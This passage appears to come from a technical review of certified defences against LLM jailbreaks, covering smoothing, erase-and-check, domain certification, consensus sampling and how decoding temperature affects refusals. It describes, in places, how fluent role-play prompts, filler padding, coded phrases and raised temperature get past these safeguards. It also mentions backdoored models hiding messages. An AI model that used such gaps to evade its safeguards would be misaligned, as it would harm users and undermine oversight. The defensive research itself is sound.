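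The repeated checks can also block harmless prompts. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would block 19% of harmless prompts. Checks on nearly identical texts are not independent, so the real figure could be lower, but tests do show a loss of accuracy on ordinary instructions. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that erase-and-check lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 38.1% to 19.3%, and GPT-3.5's from 63.2% to 47.2%. A better filter could reduce this loss without weakening the theorem.

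The other limitation is where the attack text may go. Kumar and colleagues also cover insertions elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. Allowing up to three extra tokens at arbitrary positions in a 40-token prompt requires 10,701 versions if the system tries every possible deletion. If an attacker rewrites the whole request as a story, deleting tokens doesn't recover the original. The theorem still holds with the story as P, but it guarantees only that the system detects such stories at least as well as the filter alone does.

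### Certified Semantic Smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* proposes Certified Semantic Smoothing, which builds on the general masking theorem. The system makes masked copies of the prompt. Each copy keeps the developer's instructions, the chat formatting and a random k of the N tokens in the user's message, and hides the remaining tokens from the model's attention mechanism. The model classifies each copy as a request to refuse or answer, and a majority vote decides. Fine-tuning on masked prompts teaches the model to work with the missing text.

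The certificate applies to the majority label when an attacker substitutes r tokens in the user's message, and doesn't bound the probability that a single sampled answer is harmful. The paper's threat model also lists insertions and deletions, but the proof covers only substitutions because it compares prompts position by position.

As in the earlier formula for a fixed number of visible words, a masked copy shows none of the changed tokens with probability ρ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k). In the worst case, all the other copies switch from the leading label to the runner-up, so the proof requires the leading label's margin to exceed 2(1 − ρ). But the condition in the theorem and the algorithm is a margin above 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1.

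Whether the headline results hold depends on this error. If the system keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker changes one, 70% of the copies contain the changed token. If that token makes the model comply, compliance wins the vote by 70 to 30, even if every copy led to refusal before the attack. The stated rule would still certify the original prompt if more than 70% of its copies led to refusal. The paper describes a classifier with such a trigger token to argue that its bound is tight.

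The proof supports a certificate only when ρ is above one half, so keeping 50% or more of the tokens gives no certificate against even one change. The table compares the paper's median radii with the largest radius the proof allows for a long prompt and a perfect vote. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
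|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The reported radii are also larger than the paper's sampling budget allows. With 100,000 masked copies and 99.9% confidence, even the incorrect rule cannot certify more than seven changes when the system keeps 70% of the tokens. Another table gives an average radius of 14.6 for that setting under GCG attack. Certifying 14 changes by the same rule would take over 140 million copies per prompt.

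The method can still provide a certificate after the correction, but with a much smaller radius. Keeping 10% of the tokens visible could certify up to six substitutions, but would make the model much less useful. The measured results don't depend on the theorem. According to the paper, keeping 70% of the tokens reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 84.2% to 1.2%. That is evidence about the attacks its developers ran, but the certificate at that setting doesn't cover even one changed token.

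### Rewording the prompt

Semantic smoothing rewords the prompt instead of adding character noise. It produces several versions by paraphrasing, summarising, translating or similar means, then takes a majority vote over the responses. Pratap and colleagues note that its designers make no formal claim. A smoothing certificate would be hard to obtain because a defender can't calculate how another language model's paraphrases shift when the attacker changes the prompt.

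Lin and colleagues' disrupt-and-rectify smoothing randomly alters characters or words in copies of the prompt, then has a language model repair the text through one of seven operations, including spell-checking and paraphrasing. The target model answers each repaired copy, and a majority vote determines whether the system refuses. If the vote is to accept, the system answers the original question, so the noise does not degrade the response.

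Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for the vote. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

then the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. The inequality comes from Hoeffding's general bound on averages. Lin and colleagues call the result tight, but for ten copies and a 95% guarantee it requires α = 0.89, while the exact binomial formula needs only about 0.70. For a failure probability of one in a million, Hoeffding's bound can't help with fewer than 28 copies even if every copy refuses. The exact formula gets there with ten copies if α is 0.958.

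The looseness matters less than the fact that the theorem takes α as given. It covers no set of changed prompts and would apply equally to any defence that takes a vote. To connect α to the amount of noise q, Lin and colleagues assume

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

for some positive L, so that more disruption always brings more refusals at a minimum rate. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz condition limits how fast a function can change, and this one demands that it rise. For a nonsense suffix, the assumption may hold over a useful range of q. For a persuasive story that survives paraphrasing, nothing in the theorem makes it true.

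Part of this design could support a proper certificate, because the random disruption has a known distribution and the general smoothing theorem allows any repair step after it. Lin and colleagues don't compute this certificate, which would have the same small radii as in the previous section.

The practical case for the repair step is better than the theoretical one. On Vicuna, the best version reduced GCG's success rate from 95.2% to 0 and PAIR's from 98% to 20%, while instruction-following accuracy fell only from 38.1% to 36.7%, compared with 19.8% under SmoothLLM. AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines many persuasion strategies, still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 80%, and the guarantee claimed in the paper's title doesn't cover the attacks that still succeed.

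### Testing the premises on fluent attacks

Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly fluent role-play, invented scenarios and rephrased instructions. For each defence, they stated the premise it relies on and predicted how the data would look if fluent attacks violated that premise. They recorded 13,800 evaluations, including repeated settings and multi-turn conversations.

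| Defence | Premise about the attack | Mean success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | It sits in a suffix that a few changed characters break | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | It sits in a short stretch at the end | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking words and refilling them removes it | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks it | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Its text is statistically unusual | 11.5% |

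The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It flagged no records at any of five thresholds, which is consistent with the failure of its premise, since fluent prompts look like ordinary text. The two smoothing methods that rewrite the prompt have a related problem, because a faithful rewrite of a role-play prompt is still a role-play prompt. SmoothLLM's premise fails because changing 10% of the characters in a long story leaves it readable. For erase-and-check, deleting up to half of a prompt's tokens did not change the results.

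The sixth defence monitors a whole conversation for signs that a user is splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Its published description omits a rule for combining suspicion scores across turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a standard statistical one, which is optimal if harmful turns raise the score on average. Of 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 ended in a harmful answer, and the monitor had raised an alarm in only 12.1% of these. It also raised alarms in 15.1% of the conversations without a harmful answer. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, though some may be attacks that the monitor correctly recognised.

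The evidence about whether defences help comes mainly from two of the six models, because the other four refused all 100 single-turn prompts without any defence. Undefended, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 of the prompts and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. Self-denoised smoothing halved Granite's attack success rate to 28%, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for all 30 model-defence comparisons. On Phi-4, attack success rose to 36% under the same defence.

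Pratap and colleagues put more weight on such increases. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38% (p ≈ 0.03), and they conclude that the defence weakened the model's refusals. They may be right, because noise can disguise a request from the model as well as break an attack. But they didn't correct for making 30 comparisons, which would be expected to produce one or two results this extreme by chance.

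Some of the other increases must come from sampling noise or some other difference between the runs. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0 to 11% under erase-and-check, and Gemma 4's rose from 0 to 5% under the perplexity filter. As described, both defences only block prompts, so they can't make a model comply more often. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's rise, since zero harmful answers in 100 put its average rate without a defence below 3% at 95% confidence. One response per prompt from the undefended models is too little to separate these effects, and repeated sampling would have helped.

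The audit is a preprint. Its prompts were already public, so developers may have trained the resistant models to refuse them. Its threat model assumes an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place and doesn't adapt to it. Pratap and colleagues reply that strength against adaptive prompts can't justify a defence whose premise already fails on off-the-shelf ones. This is a fair point about the premises, which failed for a whole class of easily available attacks. The theorems for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check remain true, but the proofs don't cover the success rates an operator might quote for these defences on fluent prompts.

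## Bounds that hold for every prompt

The certificates described so far cover only a few changed tokens or text added in a known place, so they do not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Another kind of bound covers every prompt, in any language and of any length, by limiting how far a system's outputs can depart from those of a second model that never sees the prompt.

### A cap relative to a reference model

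Call the second model the reference model, G. It writes text without a prompt, so it gives each response y a single fixed probability G(y). Suppose that for every prompt x and every harmful response y, the system M satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ c × G(y)

for some number c. Let H be the set of responses that the judge labels harmful. Adding up both sides over H gives

p(x) = Σ M(y | x) ≤ c × Σ G(y) = c × G(H)

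If G writes something harmful with probability 10⁻⁹ and c is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the harm probability is at most 1.024 in a million for every prompt (own arithmetic, like the other worked figures in this section). The attacker can't raise this limit by choosing x, because x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound. Even if a theorem shows that some harmful prompt always exists, that prompt can't produce harm more often than the limit allows.

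The proof requires H to be the same set for every prompt, so the judge must label the response without reading the prompt. It also requires a bound on G(H) and some way to enforce the cap. The system can still refuse any number of prompts, because the cap matters only for harmful responses.

### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, enforce the cap with a filter called VALID. Their aim is to keep a specialised chatbot, such as one for health advice, on its subject. They train a small reference model only on text about that subject. A large model L drafts the responses, and the filter then works as follows:

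1. Draw a response y from L, given the prompt.
2. Compute the probability of y under L with the prompt and under G without it.
3. Return y if log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold set by the operator.
4. Otherwise draw again, and refuse after T failed drafts.

Their theorem states that for every prompt and every response,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

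In each round, L drafts y with probability L(y | x). If y fails the test, the system never returns it. If y passes, L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and L can draft it in at most T rounds. This argument assumes only that the test uses L's actual sampling probabilities.

If a prompt makes a forbidden response very likely under L, the filter rejects that response. The attacker can therefore succeed only with prompts under which L rarely generates it.

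The bound grows in proportion to the number of drafts allowed. In a test on medical questions, allowing five drafts instead of one made the bound five times as large and roughly halved the share of good answers refused when k was above 2. Retries would be useless at a temperature near zero, because L would produce nearly the same response each time.

Length has a much larger effect because it is in the exponent. If ḡ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that G gives to the tokens of y, the bound equals T × (2^k × ḡ)^N. With k = 3, ḡ = 0.01 and one draft, each token multiplies the bound by 0.08, so a ten-token response has a bound of about 10⁻¹¹. With ḡ = 0.2, each token multiplies it by 1.6, so the bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous at any length.

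Emde and colleagues let the threshold grow with length because a fixed one would reject long answers. In their example, L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic response and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio of L's probability to G's therefore doubles with each on-topic token and grows tenfold with each off-topic token. It reaches about a million after 20 on-topic tokens or six off-topic tokens, so any fixed threshold that accepts the 20-token on-topic answer also accepts the six-token off-topic one.

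An attacker could also exploit the growing threshold. Each token of predictable filler raises the threshold by k but may add almost nothing to the ratio, so a harmful passage could pass inside a long response. Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which the attacker prompts L to repeat text to which G assigns high probability. They expect this to be difficult, because the attacker sees only whether the filter accepts a response and G was not trained on the harmful material. The theorem still holds for such responses, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

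### What the medical experiment certified

For the medical test, Llama 3 8B drafted the answers. Emde and colleagues trained the 184-million-parameter reference model from scratch on about 200,000 question-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset built from medical research. Answers about other subjects, such as geography, stood in for forbidden responses. With one draft per prompt, they could choose k so that every forbidden response in the dataset had a bound of at most 10⁻⁵. At that setting, the filter refused 15% of the good medical answers.

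On the PubMedQA benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% without the filter to 66.7% at a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. An item counted as correct if Llama chose the right option and the filter accepted the dataset's own written answer, so these scores don't show how often the filter would accept Llama's wording. The method did worse on medical questions from MMLU, scoring 37.1% at a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰.

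The figure of 10⁻⁵ also bounds only the probability of each individual forbidden response, not the overall probability of harm, and there can be a vast number of forbidden responses. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the probability of producing any forbidden response would require adding up the bounds for all of them. They consider this sum intractable, so they use the largest single bound instead and check it on a finite dataset.

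This difference affects their example of a risk calculation. A service with ten requests a second handles about 315 million a year, and they suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for an operator who can tolerate one forbidden response a year. This works if there is only one forbidden response. But a 50-token answer with two possible wordings at each token has about 10¹⁵ versions, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ on each gives a total of about 10⁶, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

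The central inequality bounds the total, but c was enormous in these experiments. The threshold that best separated medical answers from others was k = 5.35, which makes 2^(kN) about 2 × 10⁴⁸ for a 30-token response. To keep the probability of a harmful 30-token response below one in a million, G would have to write such responses with probability below 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A small model trained only on medical text may well be that unlikely to explain tax fraud, but no feasible amount of sampling could show it.

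### How many answers a cap allows

A much smaller c would make the bound provable but would also limit what the system can output. VALID can't distinguish harmful responses from useful ones, so it has to cap the probability of every response.

Let Aᵢ be the set of acceptable answers to question xᵢ. If no two questions share an acceptable answer, the probabilities of these sets under G add up to at most 1. The cap gives M(Aᵢ | xᵢ) ≤ c × G(Aᵢ), so the system's chances of answering the questions acceptably add up to at most c. With c = 1,024, it can reliably answer at most 1,024 such questions.

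A larger c allows more answers but requires a smaller G(H). The table shows what a harm bound of one in a million would take if the tester bounds G(H) by sampling at 95% confidence:

| c | Questions with different answers it can reliably answer | G(H) must be below | Harmless samples needed from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion |
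| 1 billion | 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 quadrillion |

Collecting three billion samples may be practical here, although it would not be for an ordinary prompt-by-prompt test. The tester has to collect them only once, G can be a small model, and no attacker can influence what it writes. The Clopper-Pearson method that Nazeri and colleagues use for a single prompt applies unchanged. If G were very simple, such as a table of word probabilities given the previous two words, and the judge looked for words on a list, a program could calculate G(H) exactly.

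A general assistant needs far more than 1,024 answers. That many might be enough for a chatbot that covers a shop's opening hours and return policy, but its owner could write and check the answers by hand, without any proof about probabilities.

A less rigid design has the same cap. A large model reads the prompt and picks one of 1,024 fixed hints, and a small model that sees only the hint writes the response. If G is the small model's output distribution averaged over all the hints, no prompt can make any response more than 1,024 times as likely as it is under G. The small model can word each answer freely, but it receives only ten bits of information about the prompt. Such a system could choose a topic and a format, but it couldn't summarise a document the user pasted in.

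### Harmful text that is ordinary elsewhere

Some responses are harmful only as answers to certain questions. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer when the question is about filing tax returns but not when it is about showering. A more dangerous example is "Yes" in reply to someone asking whether two medicines are safe to take together. If G produces "Yes" 1% of the time, including it in H makes the bound vacuous for any c of 100 or more, but if H leaves it out, the proof doesn't cover this harm.

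Emde and colleagues suggest training L to restate the question in its answer. H can then include the full sentence "Yes, you can take these two medicines together" when it is false. This helps with honest questions, but an attacker can ask for a short answer or set up a code in which innocent phrases stand for harmful ones. A judge that never sees the prompt can't recognise the code.

The reference model also has to distinguish harmful text from useful text on the same subject. A sentence giving a safe dose and one giving a lethal dose may differ by a single digit, and a small medical model could assign them similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues say that VALID, which keeps a model on its subject, probably cannot align it. Their method is more convincing for stopping a health chatbot from giving tax advice than for stopping it from giving bad health advice.

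### Letting the reference model see the prompt

VALID adapts an idea from copyright protection. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular protected work C. The safe model does receive the user's prompt. In the strictest version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work and every prompt, no response is more than 2^k times as likely as it is under the safe model. Summing over any set of responses E then gives

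p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E | x)

This removes the limit on the number of useful answers. Both models can give similar answers to a question about geography, so the ratio between them can stay small. However, x now appears on the right-hand side of the bound. Vyas and colleagues point out that if the prompt contains the protected text and asks for a copy, the safe model will probably copy it too. They find this reasonable for copyright, since the user supplied the text. For harmful output, the original problem returns, because someone has to bound the safe model's harm probability on every prompt an attacker might write.

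Their main construction splits the training data in two and trains one model on each half. It outputs each response with a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If C appears in only one half, the other half's model is safe for it, and

p(E | x) ≤ safe_C(E | x)/(1 − d)

where d is the total variation distance between the two models' responses to x. In their example, each model recites a different memorised text half the time and otherwise behaves identically, so the combined model recites neither. If the models differ more and d is 0.999, the bound is 1,000 times the safe model's probability.

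The split works for a novel that appears once in the data, or a few times if the data is split into more parts. It's much harder to apply to dangerous knowledge, which may be spread over thousands of documents that each express it differently. Both halves would then contain it, so neither model would be safe.

Vyas and colleagues also describe a filter that resembles VALID but keeps drawing drafts until one passes. If a draft passes with probability ν, the factor in the bound is 2^k/ν. An attacker may be able to find a prompt that makes almost every draft fail, and 1/ν is then very large. With VALID's limit of T drafts, the factor can't exceed T × 2^(kN) for any prompt.

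*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025; not the Cohen of the Gaussian smoothing theorem) proves that near access-free models can still copy training data word for word. In the main construction, a model trained by a suitably bad method reproduces a work when the prompt describes only its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. This is consistent with the inequality, because if copying is likely on that prompt, either k is large there or the safe model is itself likely to produce the work. The paper also shows that a fixed series of prompts can extract a work a few bits at a time, since the definition limits each response separately.

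### Average and maximum budgets

Later work makes the idea easier to use by applying the limit while the model writes. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a strong model that may have memorised protected books with a weaker, safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the method stays as close as possible to the strong model without exceeding a budget for divergence from the safe one. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the token budgets add up to a limit K for the whole response. The method doesn't need to discard finished drafts, and generation took about 1.1 times as long with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a strong model of 70 billion. Across six pairs of models, it closed up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one.

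For rare harm, the bound depends heavily on how the budget measures divergence. The measure that He and colleagues mainly use is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂(p(y | x)/safe(y | x)) over the system's responses. This average can stay low even if a few responses have a very large ratio. Suppose the safe model's harm probability is 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 10 bits. Capping the log ratio at 10 bits for every response limits the harm probability to at most about one in a million, but capping only the average allows it to be as high as 37%. A system reaches 37% by giving harmful responses that often and otherwise behaving exactly like the safe model.

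Vyas and colleagues can derive a useful bound from the KL version only by also assuming that the log ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ. This adds δ to the bound, so a one-in-a-million guarantee requires δ to be below one in a million. They also prove their guarantee for the maximum ratio, which is the version a safety claim about rare harm would need.

The same token-by-token limit on the maximum ratio would work with a reference model that isn't given the prompt. The system would then satisfy the central inequality with c = 2^K and never have to refuse. But once it reached the limit, it would generate the rest of its response without using the prompt.

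### Consensus sampling

All these methods need a reference model that somebody trusts. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some of a group of models are safe, without knowing which. The operator has k models and chooses a number s of them to rely on. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws a response y to the user's prompt. It then computes the probability of y under all k models and accepts y with probability

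(average of the s smallest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm accepts no response in R rounds, it abstains. It usually rejects a response that is likely under only one model, because the smallest probabilities the models assign to that response are close to zero.

In a single round, the chance of returning y is the average of the s smallest probabilities for y. This can't exceed the average over any particular s models, including the s safest. Summing over harmful responses and over R rounds gives their theorem:

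harm(x) ≤ R × (average harm probability of the s safest models on x)

Suppose two of three models each have a harm probability of 10⁻⁷ on a prompt. With s = 2 and R = 10, the combined system's harm probability is at most 10⁻⁶, even if an attacker built the third model to always give a harmful response. The theorem holds for any set of harmful responses, even if nobody can recognise them. Kalai and colleagues have in mind harm that no inspection can find, such as secret messages hidden in ordinary images.

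The risk theorem makes no assumption about how similar the models are, but the system may abstain so often that it is useless. A second theorem limits this when more than half of the models are safe. For three models with s = 2, let Δ be the overlap of the two safe ones, meaning the sum over all responses of the smaller of their two probabilities. The chance of abstaining is then at most

(1 − Δ/2)^R

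If Δ is 0.2, about 44 rounds are enough to bring abstentions below 1%, and the risk bound becomes 44 times the safe models' average.

Long responses can make the overlap tiny. Suppose one model uses a certain style with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Their overlap is 0.2 on a single choice but only 0.0018 on ten independent choices. At that overlap, the theorem guarantees an answer at least half the time only after nearly 800 rounds. Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap may be higher for real models, because a model that has started in one style tends to continue in it. They also expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. To increase overlap, they propose, among other things, having large models pass short hints to a small trusted model, much like the hint design above.

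An image experiment tested consensus sampling on an easy case, because two sources drew ordinary images from the same model and so overlapped completely. A third source hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe images reaches 12%, and the experiment doesn't test whether separately trained language models overlap enough.

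*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to reduce abstentions by keeping the rejected candidates. In one version, if every round fails, the algorithm tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of these candidates. The bound of Kalai and colleagues does not hold for this version. For example, with one round, two perfectly safe models and a third that always gives a harmful response, the algorithm draws the harmful response a third of the time and returns it in half of those cases. The probability of harm is 1 in 6, whereas ordinary consensus sampling would guarantee zero.

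Consensus sampling also fails when the models share a flaw. If a prompt makes each of three models give harmful responses 30% of the time, the theorem allows a harm probability of 1 with ten rounds. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training, than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, while some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers. Using models from different developers may make shared flaws less common, but it also tends to reduce the overlap the system needs to answer at all.

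## How temperature and other decoding settings change the probability

Most of the bounds so far hold only for one set of decoding settings. Anyone who runs an open model can change those settings, and some paid services let developers choose the temperature for each request.

### Odds to the power 1/T

Under softmax, one token is exp((z(a) − z(b))/T) times as likely as another. This ratio is the odds of a against b. If the odds are r at temperature 1, then at temperature T they are

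r^(1/T)

Suppose a model has only two possible openings, a refusal and one that always leads to a harmful answer. If the harmful opening has probability 0.001 at temperature 1, its odds are 1 to 999. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, so the probability falls to about one in a million. Raising it to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, so the probability rises to about 3%. The worked figures in this section are this report's own arithmetic.

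Lowering the temperature can also raise the risk. If the harmful opening has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, it rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.1. This can happen even when the model usually refuses. Suppose one harmful opening has probability 0.2 and eight differently worded refusals have 0.1 each. The model refuses 80% of the time at temperature 1, but the harmful opening is more likely than any single refusal, so greedy decoding always picks it.

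Heating has mixed effects too, because a harmful answer has to stay coherent. Suppose the 0.001 opening is followed by 50 further choices, each with a 1% chance at temperature 1 of a token that ruins the answer. Heating makes both the opening and the ruin more likely. The table gives the harm probability in each of the four cases:

| Temperature | Opening at 0.001 | Opening at 0.6 | Opening at 0.2 against eight refusals | Opening at 0.001, then 50 choices |
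|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0006 |
| 1.5 | 0.0099 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

So neither a lower nor a higher temperature is safer in general.

### Refusal tests at different temperatures

Changing settings such as temperature is enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful answers in models with safety training, according to an early paper, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), as summarised in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026).

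Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each refused prompt at temperature 2. Depending on the model and dataset, 84% to 98% of the samples were refusals. For 14.5% to 38% of the prompts, at least one of the ten samples was coherent and was not a refusal.

These figures don't measure harm directly, since some of the refused prompts were harmless and the first figure counts gibberish as a lost refusal. They also can't show whether raising the temperature increases risk overall. Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, so any change had to be a loss of refusals. This selection left out prompts with harmful greedy answers, which a higher temperature might improve.

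Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts whose greedy answers were harmless but not refusals. At temperature 2, 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples for these prompts were harmful. They call this a low risk, but it is roughly 10,000 times as high as a one-in-a-million risk.

Larsen tested four temperatures and found the lowest rate of full compliance with harmful requests, 3.0%, at the highest, temperature 1. He suggests that the higher temperature may have made answers less coherent. It also made the verdicts less stable. Across five random seeds, the judge's label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1, depending on the model. Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses, partly for this reason, but a prompt that gets a harmful answer every time also has a stable verdict.

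### Converting a bound to another temperature

The harm probability at one temperature doesn't determine the harm probability at another. Suppose two models each have a harm probability of 0.001 at temperature 1. The first has one harmful opening, and the second has 1,000 harmful openings with a probability of one in a million each. At temperature 2, the first model produces harmful output about 3% of the time and the second 50% of the time. A tester who only counted harmful responses at temperature 1 could not tell the two models apart.

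A general conversion has to allow for the worst case. Let R be the largest gap between any two tokens' scores at any step, and let δ = 1/T′ − 1/T. Moving from temperature T to T′ multiplies the probability of token w by exp(δz(w)), then divides it by the average of exp(δz(v)) over the old distribution. These exponentials differ from each other by at most a factor of exp(R|δ|), so no token's probability can grow by more than that. Multiplying over L tokens and adding up the harmful responses gives

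p_T′(x) ≤ exp(L × R × |1/T′ − 1/T|) × p_T(x)

For 100 tokens, a score range of 30 and a shift of 0.01 in 1/T (roughly a change in temperature from 1 to 0.99), the bound grows by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. A bound of one in a million becomes ten million, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. The temperature would have to stay between about 0.9998 and 1.0002 to keep the factor below 2.

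This factor is very pessimistic because it allows for a response made entirely of the lowest-scoring tokens. There is a better bound for any single response. When the temperature rises from T to T′, each token's new probability is at most its old one to the power T/T′, so the same is true of the whole response. Doubling the temperature can therefore raise a response's probability from 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻⁶. But if a total probability of 10⁻¹² is spread evenly over a trillion harmful responses, their individual bounds add up to 1, which gives no useful limit on the total.

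A tester who can read the next-token scores could also use importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm at one temperature by reweighting responses sampled at another. But if the sample contains no harmful responses, this estimate is zero at every temperature.

### Truncation

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Howard and colleagues explain that such methods have made high temperatures more practical by removing the unlikely tokens that would otherwise turn the output into gibberish.

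Truncation can reduce the probability of harm to zero. In the email example from the first section, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 does this by always dropping "Sure". Truncation can also raise the probability of harm. If one harmful opening has probability 0.2 and eight refusals have probability 0.1 each, keeping only the four most likely tokens leaves the harmful opening and three refusals, which doubles the probability of harm to 0.4.

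For top-p, this increase has a simple limit. The kept tokens hold at least a share p of the probability, so scaling up multiplies each by at most 1/p. Over L tokens,

p_truncated(x) ≤ p_full(x)/p^L

Top-p sampling with p = 0.99 multiplies the probability of a 100-token output by at most 2.7, so a bound proved for full sampling at the same temperature remains useful. With p = 0.9, the limit is about 38,000, and a bound of one in a million becomes 3.8%. Top-k sampling has no comparable limit, because the k tokens it keeps may hold very little of the probability.

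A bound for truncated sampling can't be converted into a bound for full sampling, because it doesn't cover responses containing tokens that truncation removed. With top-p truncation at p = 0.99, a 100-token response sampled from the full distribution has up to a 63% chance of containing at least one such token.

Full softmax sampling gives every possible string a nonzero probability, but that probability can be extremely small. With a score range of 30, a vocabulary of 100,000 and temperature 1, the guaranteed minimum for a given 20-token string is about 10⁻³⁶¹.

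Truncation might make an exact calculation possible. Without it, the tree search described earlier can't give a small upper bound because a refusal has too many possible wordings. If top-p left a single token at most steps and two tokens at only 15 steps of each response, there would be 32,768 responses, and a program could check them all. Measurements would be needed to tell whether real refusals are this predictable.

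### Why lower bounds at different temperatures are hard to compare

Nazeri and colleagues ran their tree search at five temperatures. The results for Llama 3.2 3B, with the judge that looked for three chemical names and with the ten most likely tokens available at each step, were:

| Temperature | Lower bound from the search | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.76 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.038 |
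| 0.4 | 2.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 7.77 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |

The lower bound is over a trillion times as high at temperature 0.8 as at 0.2, but this doesn't prove that the risk rose. Proving that would require the upper bound at 0.2 to be below the lower bound at 0.8, which is 5.95 × 10⁻⁷. The upper bound at 0.2 is 0.038, about 64,000 times as high.

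The search favours likely branches, so changing the temperature also changes which branches it explores. The drop between 0.8 and 1.0 could mean the risk fell or the search missed more of it.

The search can miss most of the harm, as in the earlier bank-robbery test, so the bound may barely rise even when the risk appears to rise a lot. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was given a request about network intrusion, with 20 tokens available at each step. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful outputs at temperature 0.6 and harmful outputs 10% of the time at temperature 1, but the lower bound from the search rose only from 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The number of available tokens also affects the search. In another test of the same model at temperature 1, the bound was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 10 tokens and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ with 20.

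Still, the steep fall at low temperatures roughly matches the power rule. Lowering the temperature from 0.4 to 0.2 squares the odds at each choice. Squaring the bound at 0.4, 2.29 × 10⁻¹⁰, gives about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which is within a factor of ten of the bound at 0.2. The same rough match holds for two other combinations of prompt and model.

A fairer comparison would pool the harmful responses found at all five temperatures and compute the exact probability of that set at each temperature. This would often improve the lower bounds, and it would show how the risk from known responses changes with temperature, though not the risk from undiscovered ones.

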